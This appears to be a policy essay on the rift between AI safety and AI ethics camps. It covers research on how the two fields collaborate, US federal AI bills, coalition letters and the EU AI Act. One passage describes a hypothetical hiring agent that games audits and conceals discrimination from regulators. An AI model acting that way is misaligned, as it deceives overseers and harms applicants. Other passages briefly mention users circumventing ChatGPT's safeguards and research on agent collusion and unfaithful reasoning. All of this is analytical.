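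The 15 measures also favour safety advocates' concerns more than Casper and colleagues acknowledge when they say the measures do not depend on any particular view of risk. Eleven of the measures apply to frontier systems or their developers, so they would miss a small hiring program, as compute thresholds would. To produce evidence about discrimination, a law would also have to make deployers keep records of their decisions and publish rejection rates by group.

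### A problem of control or a problem of power

The camps can agree that the hiring agent discriminates and still disagree about why. Suppose the employer told it to choose people who were likely to stay for three years. Disabled employees had tended to leave sooner because the company refused to adapt their workstations, so the agent learned to reject disabled applicants. The agent did what the employer asked, so more control over it would only make the discrimination more reliable. The present-harms camp's diagnosis is most convincing in a case like this, where the cause lies in how the company treats its staff and in its power to decide what counts as a good employee.

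Now suppose the employer wanted a fair agent and told it not to discriminate, but the agent discriminated anyway because its training had rewarded it for passing audits rather than for treating people fairly. The employer's good intentions and the applicants' legal rights made no difference, since nobody could make the agent respect them. Here the safety camp has the better explanation. The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point in December 2022, after users had got round ChatGPT's safeguards against racist slurs and drug recipes, and Häggström agrees with him. Alexander wrote that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs" and that neither camp would get what it wanted until they did.

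Both causes can operate in the same system, and each can make the other worse. An employer with no obligation to explain its decisions has little reason to look for hidden behaviour. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a related argument from the safety side, that problems of fairness and accountability could threaten human survival once AI is powerful enough. But it warns that a safety method may work on today's systems and fail on more capable ones, which would create false confidence. Fixing the hiring agent therefore might not help prevent extinction.

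The two camps also assign responsibility differently. According to Bristow and colleagues, the present-harms camp holds that developers can choose what they build and should answer for it. The safety camp gives more weight to competition between companies and countries, which leaves each developer less choice.

### Technical assurance, rights and limits on use

Safety researchers want assurance that an agent will behave as well in use as it did in testing. They study a model's internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour and monitor the system after release. Without such methods, a regulator may be unable to tell whether a company has obeyed the law. For example, an applicant's right to equal treatment is hard to enforce if the agent can conceal a violation.

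The present-harms camp puts more trust in rights, participation and limits on use. Applicants could appeal to a person, disabled workers could help decide whether the employer uses the agent at all, and a legislature could forbid its use in hiring. The main advantage of these remedies is that they need no technical breakthrough. For example, a ban would protect applicants even if nobody ever learned how the agent works.

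Each approach leaves a gap. An accurate and well-monitored agent may still give a rejected applicant no chance to challenge its decision. An appeal comes after the harm, and a ban on hiring agents does not cover the same model when a bank uses it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller report engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system. That is sometimes true, but engineers cannot supply the missing detail on their own. Someone must first decide which groups' interview rates to compare and how large a difference is acceptable. Engineers can then limit the difference, but they have no special authority to make those decisions.

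The camps can borrow each other's methods. Roytburg and Miller suggest that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings could improve bias audits. In the hiring example, these tools might show that the agent penalises gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have been ill. Methods for involving the public could help safety researchers decide which human values an AI system should follow.

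However, some safeguards conflict with each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites research in which methods for reducing toxic speech biased models against marginalised groups. It recommends studying such interactions systematically, including who is harmed when one safeguard undermines another.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They began with about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They found that 83.1% of the ties between co-authors were between researchers in the same field. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the share would have been about 50%.

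But in the same data, 51% of authors with at least two papers are classed as mixed because their work contains keywords from both fields. The 83.1% figure apparently doesn't account for them. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were with others in ethics. If all the remaining ties were between the two fields, there were about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each tie between them. That puts 4.9 of every 5.9 ties within a field, or 83%, without counting any ties to mixed authors. The calculation must therefore have omitted mixed authors or assigned each of them to a field. If it omitted them, the headline figure excludes half of the researchers, including those most likely to connect the two sides.

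The label "mixed" is unreliable too. An author with twenty safety papers counts as mixed if one of them contains a single ethics keyword, which exaggerates the overlap. Keywords can also exaggerate the divide, since ethics researchers tend to write about "transparency" and safety researchers about "interpretability" when both want to know why a model produced an answer.

Roytburg and Miller also say that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In their detailed results, the best-connected 5% of authors account for 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still accounted for 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors, and it is little evidence about the divide.

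A better measure is the percentage of pairs of safety and ethics researchers who are connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. This was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The separation is real but moderate, and it concerns collaboration, not agreement. Researchers who seldom write papers together may still support the same laws.

### What the two fields write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 3,555 papers. About half came from two ethics conferences, and the rest came from an earlier review of safety research and from laboratories and individuals known for safety work. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers covered how algorithms manage workers, unequal environmental damage and the lack of any way to challenge automated decisions, while safety papers covered AI that improves itself, collusion between agents and models whose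 stated reasoning does not match how they reached an answer.

The fields also share several subjects, though they usually ask different questions about them.

| Shared subject | Typical concern in ethics papers | Typical concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Whether people can understand and act on a decision about them | Whether engineers can understand and control the model |
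| Benchmarks | Whether tests capture fair outcomes | Whether tests reveal unreliable or dangerous behaviour |
| Training data | Where the data came from and who owns it | What the model memorises and how it handles new cases |
| Changing conditions | Whether a system stays fair | Whether a system keeps working |
| Governance | Who is liable for harm | Whether the system is reliable throughout its life |

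The language of the two fields has become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Similar language is also weak evidence of agreement, because papers with opposing views may use the same words.

To study the tension directly, the researchers distinguished four ways a paper can treat the other field. A language model sorted the papers by how directly they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the concerns of both.

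| Treatment of the other field | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Not discussing the other field's positions | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging both fields but keeping their work separate | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Working through differences and looking for joint solutions | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Trying mainly to discredit the other field | 32 |

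More than 95% of the papers were disengaged, but this is weaker evidence of a rift than it appears. A fairness paper that uses a technique from safety research still counts as disengaged unless it discusses safety as a field, and most technical papers don't need to. Human checks of 272 papers agreed reasonably well with the model's scores, though far from perfectly.

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics and six from safety, which supports Häggström's impression that the hostility comes mostly from one side. But the numbers are small, and the collection leaves out blogs and social media, where people tend to be ruder. Safety papers were also more likely to try to bridge the two groups, by 38 to 21.

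About three-quarters of the papers from each field that engaged with the other field questioned what safety claims and tests can prove. The largest opportunity for cooperation that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify is for the two fields to work out together what a good evaluation can establish.

### Whether "diametrically opposed" is accurate

Bell and Rotenberg were right to reject the phrase "diametrically opposed" in The Hill, at least as a description of the camps' general aims. If they were, progress for one camp would be a loss for the other, but both would want to expose the hiring agent's deception. In the research, open attacks are rare and several subjects overlap. A philosophically minded researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same".

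People who want AI to advance as fast as possible are more obvious opponents for each camp than the other camp is, and Häggström would like the two camps to unite against them. But alliances vary with the question. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued alongside Yann LeCun, an opponent of heavy regulation. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued against them.

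Torres instead groups the safety camp with those who want faster progress, because both have roots in the same techno-optimistic movements. Häggström concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic give this view some support, since they endorse warnings about extinction while racing to develop AI. But a movement's origins cannot show that its current arguments are wrong, and many in the safety camp now want to slow development.

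Häggström's own explanation of his opponents has a similar weakness. He suggests that some ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction because they are used to mocking science fiction, or because a disaster that kills everyone does not fit a politics of privileged and marginalised groups. He calls this speculative, and even if it were correct, it would not show that they were wrong about the danger.

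One conflict would remain even if each camp accepted the other's evidence. Many safety researchers hope that people will eventually build a superhuman AI that shares human values and benefits everyone. Torres considers superintelligence an inherently Western and colonial project and would reject it even if its makers could control it. The two sides are "diametrically opposed" on that question, but both have reason to oppose building such a system until somebody learns how to control it.

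## Where the two groups' policies conflict and where they agree

Whether people agree about why AI is dangerous doesn't determine whether they want the same laws. Whether the safety and present-harms camps could support one comprehensive policy therefore depends on which rules each would accept.

### Eleven policy instruments

The table gives each camp's typical view of eleven policy instruments, though many people in each camp hold a different view. The camps agree where one rule would serve both, differ in priority where each could have the rule it wants without harming the other, and conflict where a rule that helps one would harm the other.

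| Instrument | Safety camp | Present-harms camp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Tests for dangerous abilities and deception | Tests for unfair effects on people | Agree |
| Incident reporting | Stolen models, loss of control, near misses | Wrongful arrests, refused benefits, harm to children | Agree |
| Disclosure | Safety plans and test results | Training data and effects on different groups | Differ in priority |
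| Whistleblower protection | Staff who report dangers that break no law | Staff and contractors who report abuse or unfairness | Agree |
| Liability | Useful, but too weak against catastrophe | A main route to compensation | Agree, unless a law offers immunity |
| Licensing | Officials can stop a dangerous model in time | The largest companies gain more power | Conflict |
| Limits on open-weight models | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Outsiders need models they can inspect | Conflict |
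| Compute thresholds | They single out the most capable models | They miss small, harmful systems | Differ in priority |
| Bans on uses | Control of weapons of mass destruction | Surveillance, policing, hiring | Differ in priority |
| Export controls | They limit who can train frontier models | They concentrate AI in a few countries | Conflict |
| Pauses | Training stops until control is possible | Today's products stay in use | Differ in priority |

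The two groups can support the same policy but disagree about its details. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, contains several examples. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed.

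In Bullock's summary, a reportable incident was essentially either the theft of a model's weights or model behaviour that suggested a catastrophe. A benefits program that wrongly cut off 10,000 people would probably not have counted. The draft required safety plans but would have overridden a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had asked for disclosure of training data in their reply to the pause letter, and a developer could easily publish both that and a safety plan.

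Both camps want auditors who do not depend on the companies they inspect. Under Illinois' new frontier law, the developer pays its auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. The federal draft would have let an agency license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licences. California is to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The camps could still compete for the auditor's time. If an auditor spends 95 days of a 100-day audit on biological weapons, five remain for discrimination, so a law meant to serve both camps has to name both subjects.

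The draft's whistleblower clause protected only people who reported a violation of federal law. Bullock objects that lawful work on a frontier model may still endanger the public, and prefers a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. That wording still might not protect an engineer who reports that a lending program treats people unfairly but legally. Widening it to cover such reports would not harm the safety camp's interests.

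Both camps want developers to pay for harm, but liability deters catastrophes less effectively than smaller harms. If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion, the expected damage is $100 billion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. Safety advocates therefore also want rules that apply before an accident. The camps conflict if a law gives developers immunity in return for audits, as Ball's plan for private regulators would in cases of misuse. A safety advocate might accept that exchange, but a woman whose face a stranger put into a sexual deepfake could lose her right to sue the developer.

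The two groups argue over compute thresholds, bans on particular uses and pauses in training, but their policies on these conflict less than one might expect from the arguments. A compute threshold leaves out a small hiring program, but another clause can regulate hiring programs of any size. Legislators can ban both police face recognition and AI control of nuclear weapons. A pause in training does little for people harmed by existing products, but it does not make their situation worse.

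### Licensing, open-weight models and chips

The two groups conflict most clearly over licensing, because limiting who can train powerful models makes oversight easier but also concentrates power. Suppose twelve companies want to train models above a compute threshold, but only four can afford the $40 million in tests, security and legal work that a licence requires. Officials then have fewer developers to watch, and they can refuse permission before a dangerous model exists. But the four companies also face less competition, and the regulator relies on them for expertise. Once hospitals and ministries depend on their models, officials may hesitate to withdraw a licence even when they should, which would weaken the safety that licensing was supposed to provide.

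Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by charging fees in proportion to revenue, paying for the tests from public funds and forbidding licensed companies to sign exclusive deals. They cannot remove it entirely, because each time a regulator refuses a license, there is one fewer developer in the market.

Officials may impose licensing even without a licensing law. Bullock describes the export order that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 as a de facto licensing regime, which officials improvised without due process for the company. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators later discussed a formal power to block unsafe models, which a developer could challenge in federal court. People who distrust concentrated power have some reason to prefer the formal power, since an improvised order gives outsiders even less say.

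Open-weight models raise a similar problem. A university can download one and test it for bias without permission, and a small company can adapt it to a language that large developers neglect. If a law forbids the release, both depend on whatever access the developer chooses to sell. The safety camp wants limits because nobody can recall a released model. The present-harms camp also has reason to want limits, because many tools for making sexual deepfakes are adapted from open image models. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* cites a study in which 96% of deepfake models targeted women.

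The conflict is smaller if limits apply only to models that fail a test for a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, and if the law guarantees outside researchers secure access to those models. A small company that wanted to build on a restricted model would still be worse off.

Export controls can keep chips from a developer who would use them recklessly. They also affect which countries can build advanced AI, so anyone who objects to a few rich countries holding that power has reason to oppose the controls. The safety camp is also divided, because controls may slow a rival country or lead it to race harder.

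### Why one policy for both looks hard to reach

Only three of the eleven instruments cause a direct conflict, yet a comprehensive policy may still be hard to pass. The argument that it is has three premises:

1. The camps want to regulate different targets, chiefly frontier developers for one and deployers for the other.
2. Legislatures have little time, so a law for one camp delays a law for the other.
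3. Opponents can offer one camp what it wants at the other's expense.

The first premise is largely true, but it makes a joint law easier in one respect. A testing duty on OpenAI and an anti-discrimination duty on employers bind different companies, so one bill can impose both without contradiction. Legislators often put unrelated subjects in one bill because each attracts votes. The Great American AI Act had 45 sections, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists fraud, workforce training and data-centre energy efficiency among the Act's subjects.

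Broad bills also attract opposition. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July, the draft's sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on its rules for frontier developers, which the Commerce Department would oversee.

Limited time did affect the Senate in 2026. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety (Stan reports). In that case, a present harm displaced a catastrophic one, the reverse of what the distraction claim predicts. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by mid-September, Congress had almost no time left to act before the election.

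However, the senators' main difficulty was disagreement. Cruz explained the standstill in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026): "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Neither obstacle came from the split between the camps. A shortage of time is also a reason to combine the two subjects in one bill, which needs only one place on the calendar.

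### A hypothetical bill that splits the coalition

The third premise is the most serious. A hypothetical federal bill would require developers to test frontier models and would override state laws against algorithmic discrimination. Each group scores both parts of the bill, with zero representing no bill. The scores are invented, and one group's points can't be compared with another's.

| Part of the bill | Safety camp | Present-harms camp | Industry |
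|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model testing | +10 | +1 | −4 |
| Cancelling state anti-discrimination law | −2 | −10 | +9 |
| Total | +8 | −9 | +5 |

The safety camp and the industry both gain from the bill, so they have reason to pass it together over the present-harms camp's objections. This could happen even if the safety and present-harms camps liked and respected each other. To win the safety camp's support, the industry mostly trades away protections that the present-harms camp values.

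The simplest fix is a clause that keeps the state laws in force. With that clause, the two camps' totals become +10 and +1, but the industry's total drops to −4 and it will fight the bill.

A federal anti-discrimination duty, at least as strict as the state laws and enforceable nationwide, might attract more support. Suppose it is worth +12 to the present-harms camp, because it would also protect people in states without such a law. Suppose also that it is worth +1 to the safety camp and −3 to the industry, which would still get one rule in place of many. The totals then become +9 for the safety camp, +3 for the present-harms camp and +2 for the industry.

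The present-harms camp also has to believe that it will get the new duty. If it thinks the duty has only a 70% chance of surviving amendments and lawsuits, the clause is worth 8.4 points instead of 12, and the camp's total falls to −0.6. The bill could solve this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duty takes effect. This would preserve the old protection if the duty failed and raise the camp's expected total to +2.4.

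The safety camp might refuse the original bill even at +8, because next year's bill could offer a discrimination rule in exchange for cancelling state laws on frontier models. The safety camp would then want allies who remembered its earlier support.

### How a similar bargain fared in 2026

Congress has considered real bargains of this kind, but the proposal that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025 gave neither camp anything. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws would replace them "with nothing" and block lawsuits over fraud, discrimination and wrongful death.

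The Great American AI Act offered more, with the duties on frontier developers and $100 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates AI. In return, states would be unable for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. State laws on the use of AI would stay in force, so in principle an employer would still have to obey a rule against biased hiring software.

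More than 130 organisations opposed the draft in the letter that Check My Ads published. They argued that the line between development and use would not work in practice. A company often has to train a model differently to stop it from refusing loans because of race, so it could claim that a rule against biased lending regulates development. Even if the company would eventually lose in court, a state attorney general with a small budget might not risk years of litigation.

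Bullock, who works mainly on catastrophic risk, also expected courts to read the clause broadly. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By similar reasoning, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override the weaker law that replaced Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, and might override state laws on children's chatbots. It would also block stricter state laws on frontier models in the following years. Bullock concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

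The industry could not win over the safety camp as easily as in the hypothetical, because that camp would have lost far more than two points if state law were cancelled. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI safety, signed the opposition letter alongside the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and several unions. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, separately asked Congress to remove the override, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

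Narrowing the bill might divide its critics. Bullock predicted that most of the safety camp would support the bill, or at least stop opposing it, if it clearly cancelled only the state frontier laws it replaced. Child-safety advocates might do the same. The present-harms camp would lose much less under such a bill than under the hypothetical one, but it would also gain little.

The FRONTIER Act tested this in part. Its sponsors narrowed the override and strengthened the audits, after which Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Another Capitol Releases item quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, who had some concerns about the draft and called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but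 Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the override and said whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The offer divided the critics, but not by camp. Public Knowledge, which is closer to the present-harms camp than Americans for Responsible Innovation is, accepted the bill first.

### Arnold and Toner's shared agenda

Arnold and Toner, who blamed the feud between the camps for helping technology lobbyists, also proposed an agenda that each camp could support for its own reasons. It begins with more expertise in government, through higher salaries, faster hiring and properly funded agencies. They also want public money for the science of measuring AI, because companies can pick the test results that make them look good.

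The rest of the agenda would draw on that expertise. Federal agencies could buy certain AI systems only if an independent auditor had certified them, and a public board could supervise the auditors, as one already does for American accounting firms. A government body with investigative powers would track AI incidents, as in aviation. Companies whose systems affect people's rights or safety would disclose their training data, internal tests and risk management. Arnold and Toner also want the law to make clear who is liable for harm.

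The organisations that signed the opposition letter called the draft's provisions on federal audits and enforcement "legitimate proposals" and said Congress should consider them without the override. These groups, which included the AI Now Institute, therefore accepted much of the agenda in substance but objected to the override attached to it.

But the two groups can agree on a policy instrument without settling what it is for. Britain already had a public testing body of the kind Arnold and Toner recommended, and in 2025 the government shifted its focus away from bias. A law that funds "AI measurement" without mentioning discrimination can end up serving only the safety camp.

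The agenda also produces more information than protection. An audit can find a model dangerous or unfair, but somebody must have the power to order a change. Bullock found this gap in the Great American AI Act, which let officials punish a developer for not hiring an auditor but did not clearly require the developer to fix the problems the auditor found. Liability gives companies a reason to act on bad results, though mainly for harms that victims can prove and companies can pay for.

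Arnold and Toner acknowledge that these measures would be difficult to pass and are not a comprehensive agenda. They leave out licensing and open-weight models, where the camps conflict most. The list is a sound starting point, but a coalition that agreed on all of it would still have no common answer if industry offered to accept audits in exchange for cancelling state laws.

### Agreement without shared reasons

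Constitutional lawyers call this kind of cooperation an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend it to the two camps, which they describe as focused on near-term and long-term concerns. It suits problems that need action before the underlying disagreement is likely to be resolved. Stix and Maas's best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in which countries agreed on a list of rights while disagreeing about where rights come from.

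They suggest four subjects on which the camps could cooperate:

- norms for publishing research that others might misuse
- military AI
- disinformation
- protection from surveillance and manipulation

The present-harms camp might worry about a government using AI to watch its citizens today, while the safety camp might worry about a government using AI to impose its values permanently. Both would support a law that restricts the AI tools such governments would use.

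Stix and Maas argue from history that experts have more influence when they are united. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel between two scientists in 2003 split the field into opposing sides. By contrast, the scientists who campaigned against anti-ballistic missile defences agreed on concrete policies, built relationships with officials and helped lay the groundwork for the 1972 treaty. The contrast is suggestive, but Stix and Maas picked a few cases to illustrate a point, and the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to sign.

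Stix and Maas also identify three weaknesses in such agreements. An agreement may be brittle because nobody has worked out its limits. For example, two camps that support the same audit law could disagree when an auditor finds an open-weight model fair but dangerous, because they never decided which finding should determine its release. A quick agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Finally, an agreement on phrases such as "responsible AI development" may hide the disagreement without committing anyone to anything. Stix and Maas consider this last weakness the worst, and advise the camps to agree on specific policies instead of principles.

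An agreement between the camps also does not stop either from accepting a third party's offer. To survive a bill like the hypothetical one, the agreement would have to cover what each camp will refuse as well as what both support. For instance, the safety camp could promise to oppose any bill that weakened discrimination law, and the present-harms camp could promise to oppose any that weakened frontier testing, without either having to accept the other's view of the future.

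### The coalitions since October 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it was safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition. Among the signatories are five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, according to *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* in Transformer, whose publisher receives donations from the institute. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter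 on AI safety.

The statement fits the description of an incompletely theorized agreement well. Its preamble lists unemployment, lost civil liberties, national security and extinction, and a signatory needs to care about only one of them. The statement also calls for a particular action, although it does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

It is much weaker evidence that the two camps could agree on a comprehensive policy. The political distance between Bannon and Rice does not show that both camps support the ban. None of the prominent signatories Transformer named leads a present-harms organisation, and the ban would do nothing for someone an existing system had rejected for a job.

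A later project brought in more of the present-harms camp. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which combines a ban on superintelligence with data rights, protection of children, liability for developers and opposition to AI monopolies. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, evangelical leaders and Yoshua Bengio among the declaration's supporters. Meredith Whittaker, who had dismissed the danger of extinction as a ghost story, also endorsed it.

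The declaration is vague in the way Stix and Maas warned about. Its signatories agree only with the "spirit" of its 33 principles. They want to prevent monopolies and to require independent review of highly autonomous systems before development, but they do not explain how to require review without the concentration that licensing can cause. None of the principles mentions discrimination, the subject the present-harms camp is best known for. Leaving it out probably made it easier for conservatives and progressives to sign together.

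The letter against the Great American AI Act covered both camps' concerns, including biased hiring, unequal medical care, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its signatories united to reject the bill and asked Congress for a strong federal minimum, but they did not say in detail what that minimum should contain.

In a more specific letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September, 20 organisations asked senators for binding safety standards set by government, compulsory independent audits of advanced AI, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm signed it with Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and Common Cause. Public Knowledge and Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed, although their reactions to the FRONTIER Act had differed two months earlier. Eight of the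 20 had also signed the letter against the Great American AI Act.

Of the four, this comes closest to what Stix and Maas recommend, because it commits its signatories to particular policies. However, its federal standards cover only advanced AI. It does not mention discrimination, and the AI Now Institute and Data & Society did not sign it. The present-harms camp would benefit mainly from the demand to leave states free to pass their own laws. That demand works like the hypothetical bill's clause preserving state law and has the same political drawback, because companies would have to accept new federal duties without getting the single national rule that most of them want.

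## The European Union's attempt at one law for both kinds of risk

The European Union has passed the kind of comprehensive policy that American coalitions have mostly asked for in letters. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers both biased hiring software and dangerous frontier models. Transformer lists it among the measures that both camps supported. Their differences did not prevent a joint law in Europe, although the parts that matter most to each camp have since fared very differently.

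The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes European laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend and pass them. Companies can lobby all three institutions, and again when the Commission works out the details.

### What the Act contains and what applies now

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, reading employees' emotions and building face recognition databases from pictures scraped from the internet. The next tier is "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. AI that keeps a product such as a medical device safe can also count as high-risk. A company that builds a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These rules would cover the hiring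 agent that rejected disabled applicants, however little computing power it needed.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, and most must also document their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

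The dates below come from the amended law and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service last updated on 21 October 2026.

| Part of the Act | Camp it mainly serves | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | Present-harms | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | Present-harms | In force since 2 December 2026 |
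| Duties for all general-purpose models | Both | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Safety | Same dates |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Both | In force since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for older systems |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Present-harms | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
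| High-risk AI in regulated products | Present-harms | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

Developers whose general-purpose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The 2023 negotiations and Mistral

The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, regulated particular uses of AI and barely touched general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, two leading members of Parliament suggested treating systems like it as high-risk. By June 2023 Parliament had settled on lighter duties for what people then called "foundation models".

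Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reported in *Byte by byte* (2023) that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings, two-thirds of them (185) with industry, up from 56% in the previous four years.

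These figures show unequal access, but they are rough. For the Parliament, the researchers searched the descriptions of meetings for AI, so they would have missed a conversation about AI at a meeting listed as "digital policy". Their categories put all businesses on one side, including any publishers' association that wanted stricter copyright rules. Until November 2023, only members of Parliament with certain formal roles had to report their meetings. The counts also leave out national governments, which caused the greatest upheaval in the negotiations.

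The documents the group obtained are better evidence, because they show what companies wanted. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which would have left most duties to deployers. During the final negotiations, it asked governments to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of clauses, a level of detail few advocacy groups would have the staff to match.

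In November, France, Germany and Italy blocked binding rules on the development of foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) called this the result of intense lobbying by the largest technology companies. That explanation gives too little weight to Mistral, the French start-up, which had raised €105 million soon after its launch that spring. Former minister Cédric O, by then a Mistral adviser and shareholder, wrote that the rules would effectively ban European language models. He also helped organise an open letter against them from 150 European companies. The French government hoped that Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI, so it had its own reason to oppose the rules, as Google and Microsoft did.

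The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The Act that emerged in December imposes binding duties on developers and requires the summary of training material that the American companies had opposed. But it does not require independent experts to evaluate models or cover models that a developer uses only for its own research. Microsoft had asked for something close to both omissions, which weaken the Act mainly from the safety camp's point of view. Mistral benefited from the compute threshold, which was higher than the training compute of any model it had released by then, and from lighter duties for open-weight models below that threshold.

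### How discrimination became optional in the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should test for systemic risk. It leaves that to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply. Independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, with support from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

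Nearly 400 organisations took part in drafting the EU's AI code of practice, and Google complained that other groups heavily outnumbered developers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that developers had much better access. They attended separate workshops with the experts in charge, while everyone else submitted written questions before crowded online meetings, where participants voted on the questions and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) also accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end.

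Consultants who helped the AI Office run the process also had ties to the industry, and one had recently won a partner award from Microsoft. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman. The ties deserved scrutiny, but the consultants mainly organised meetings and summarised comments, and a public management expert told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

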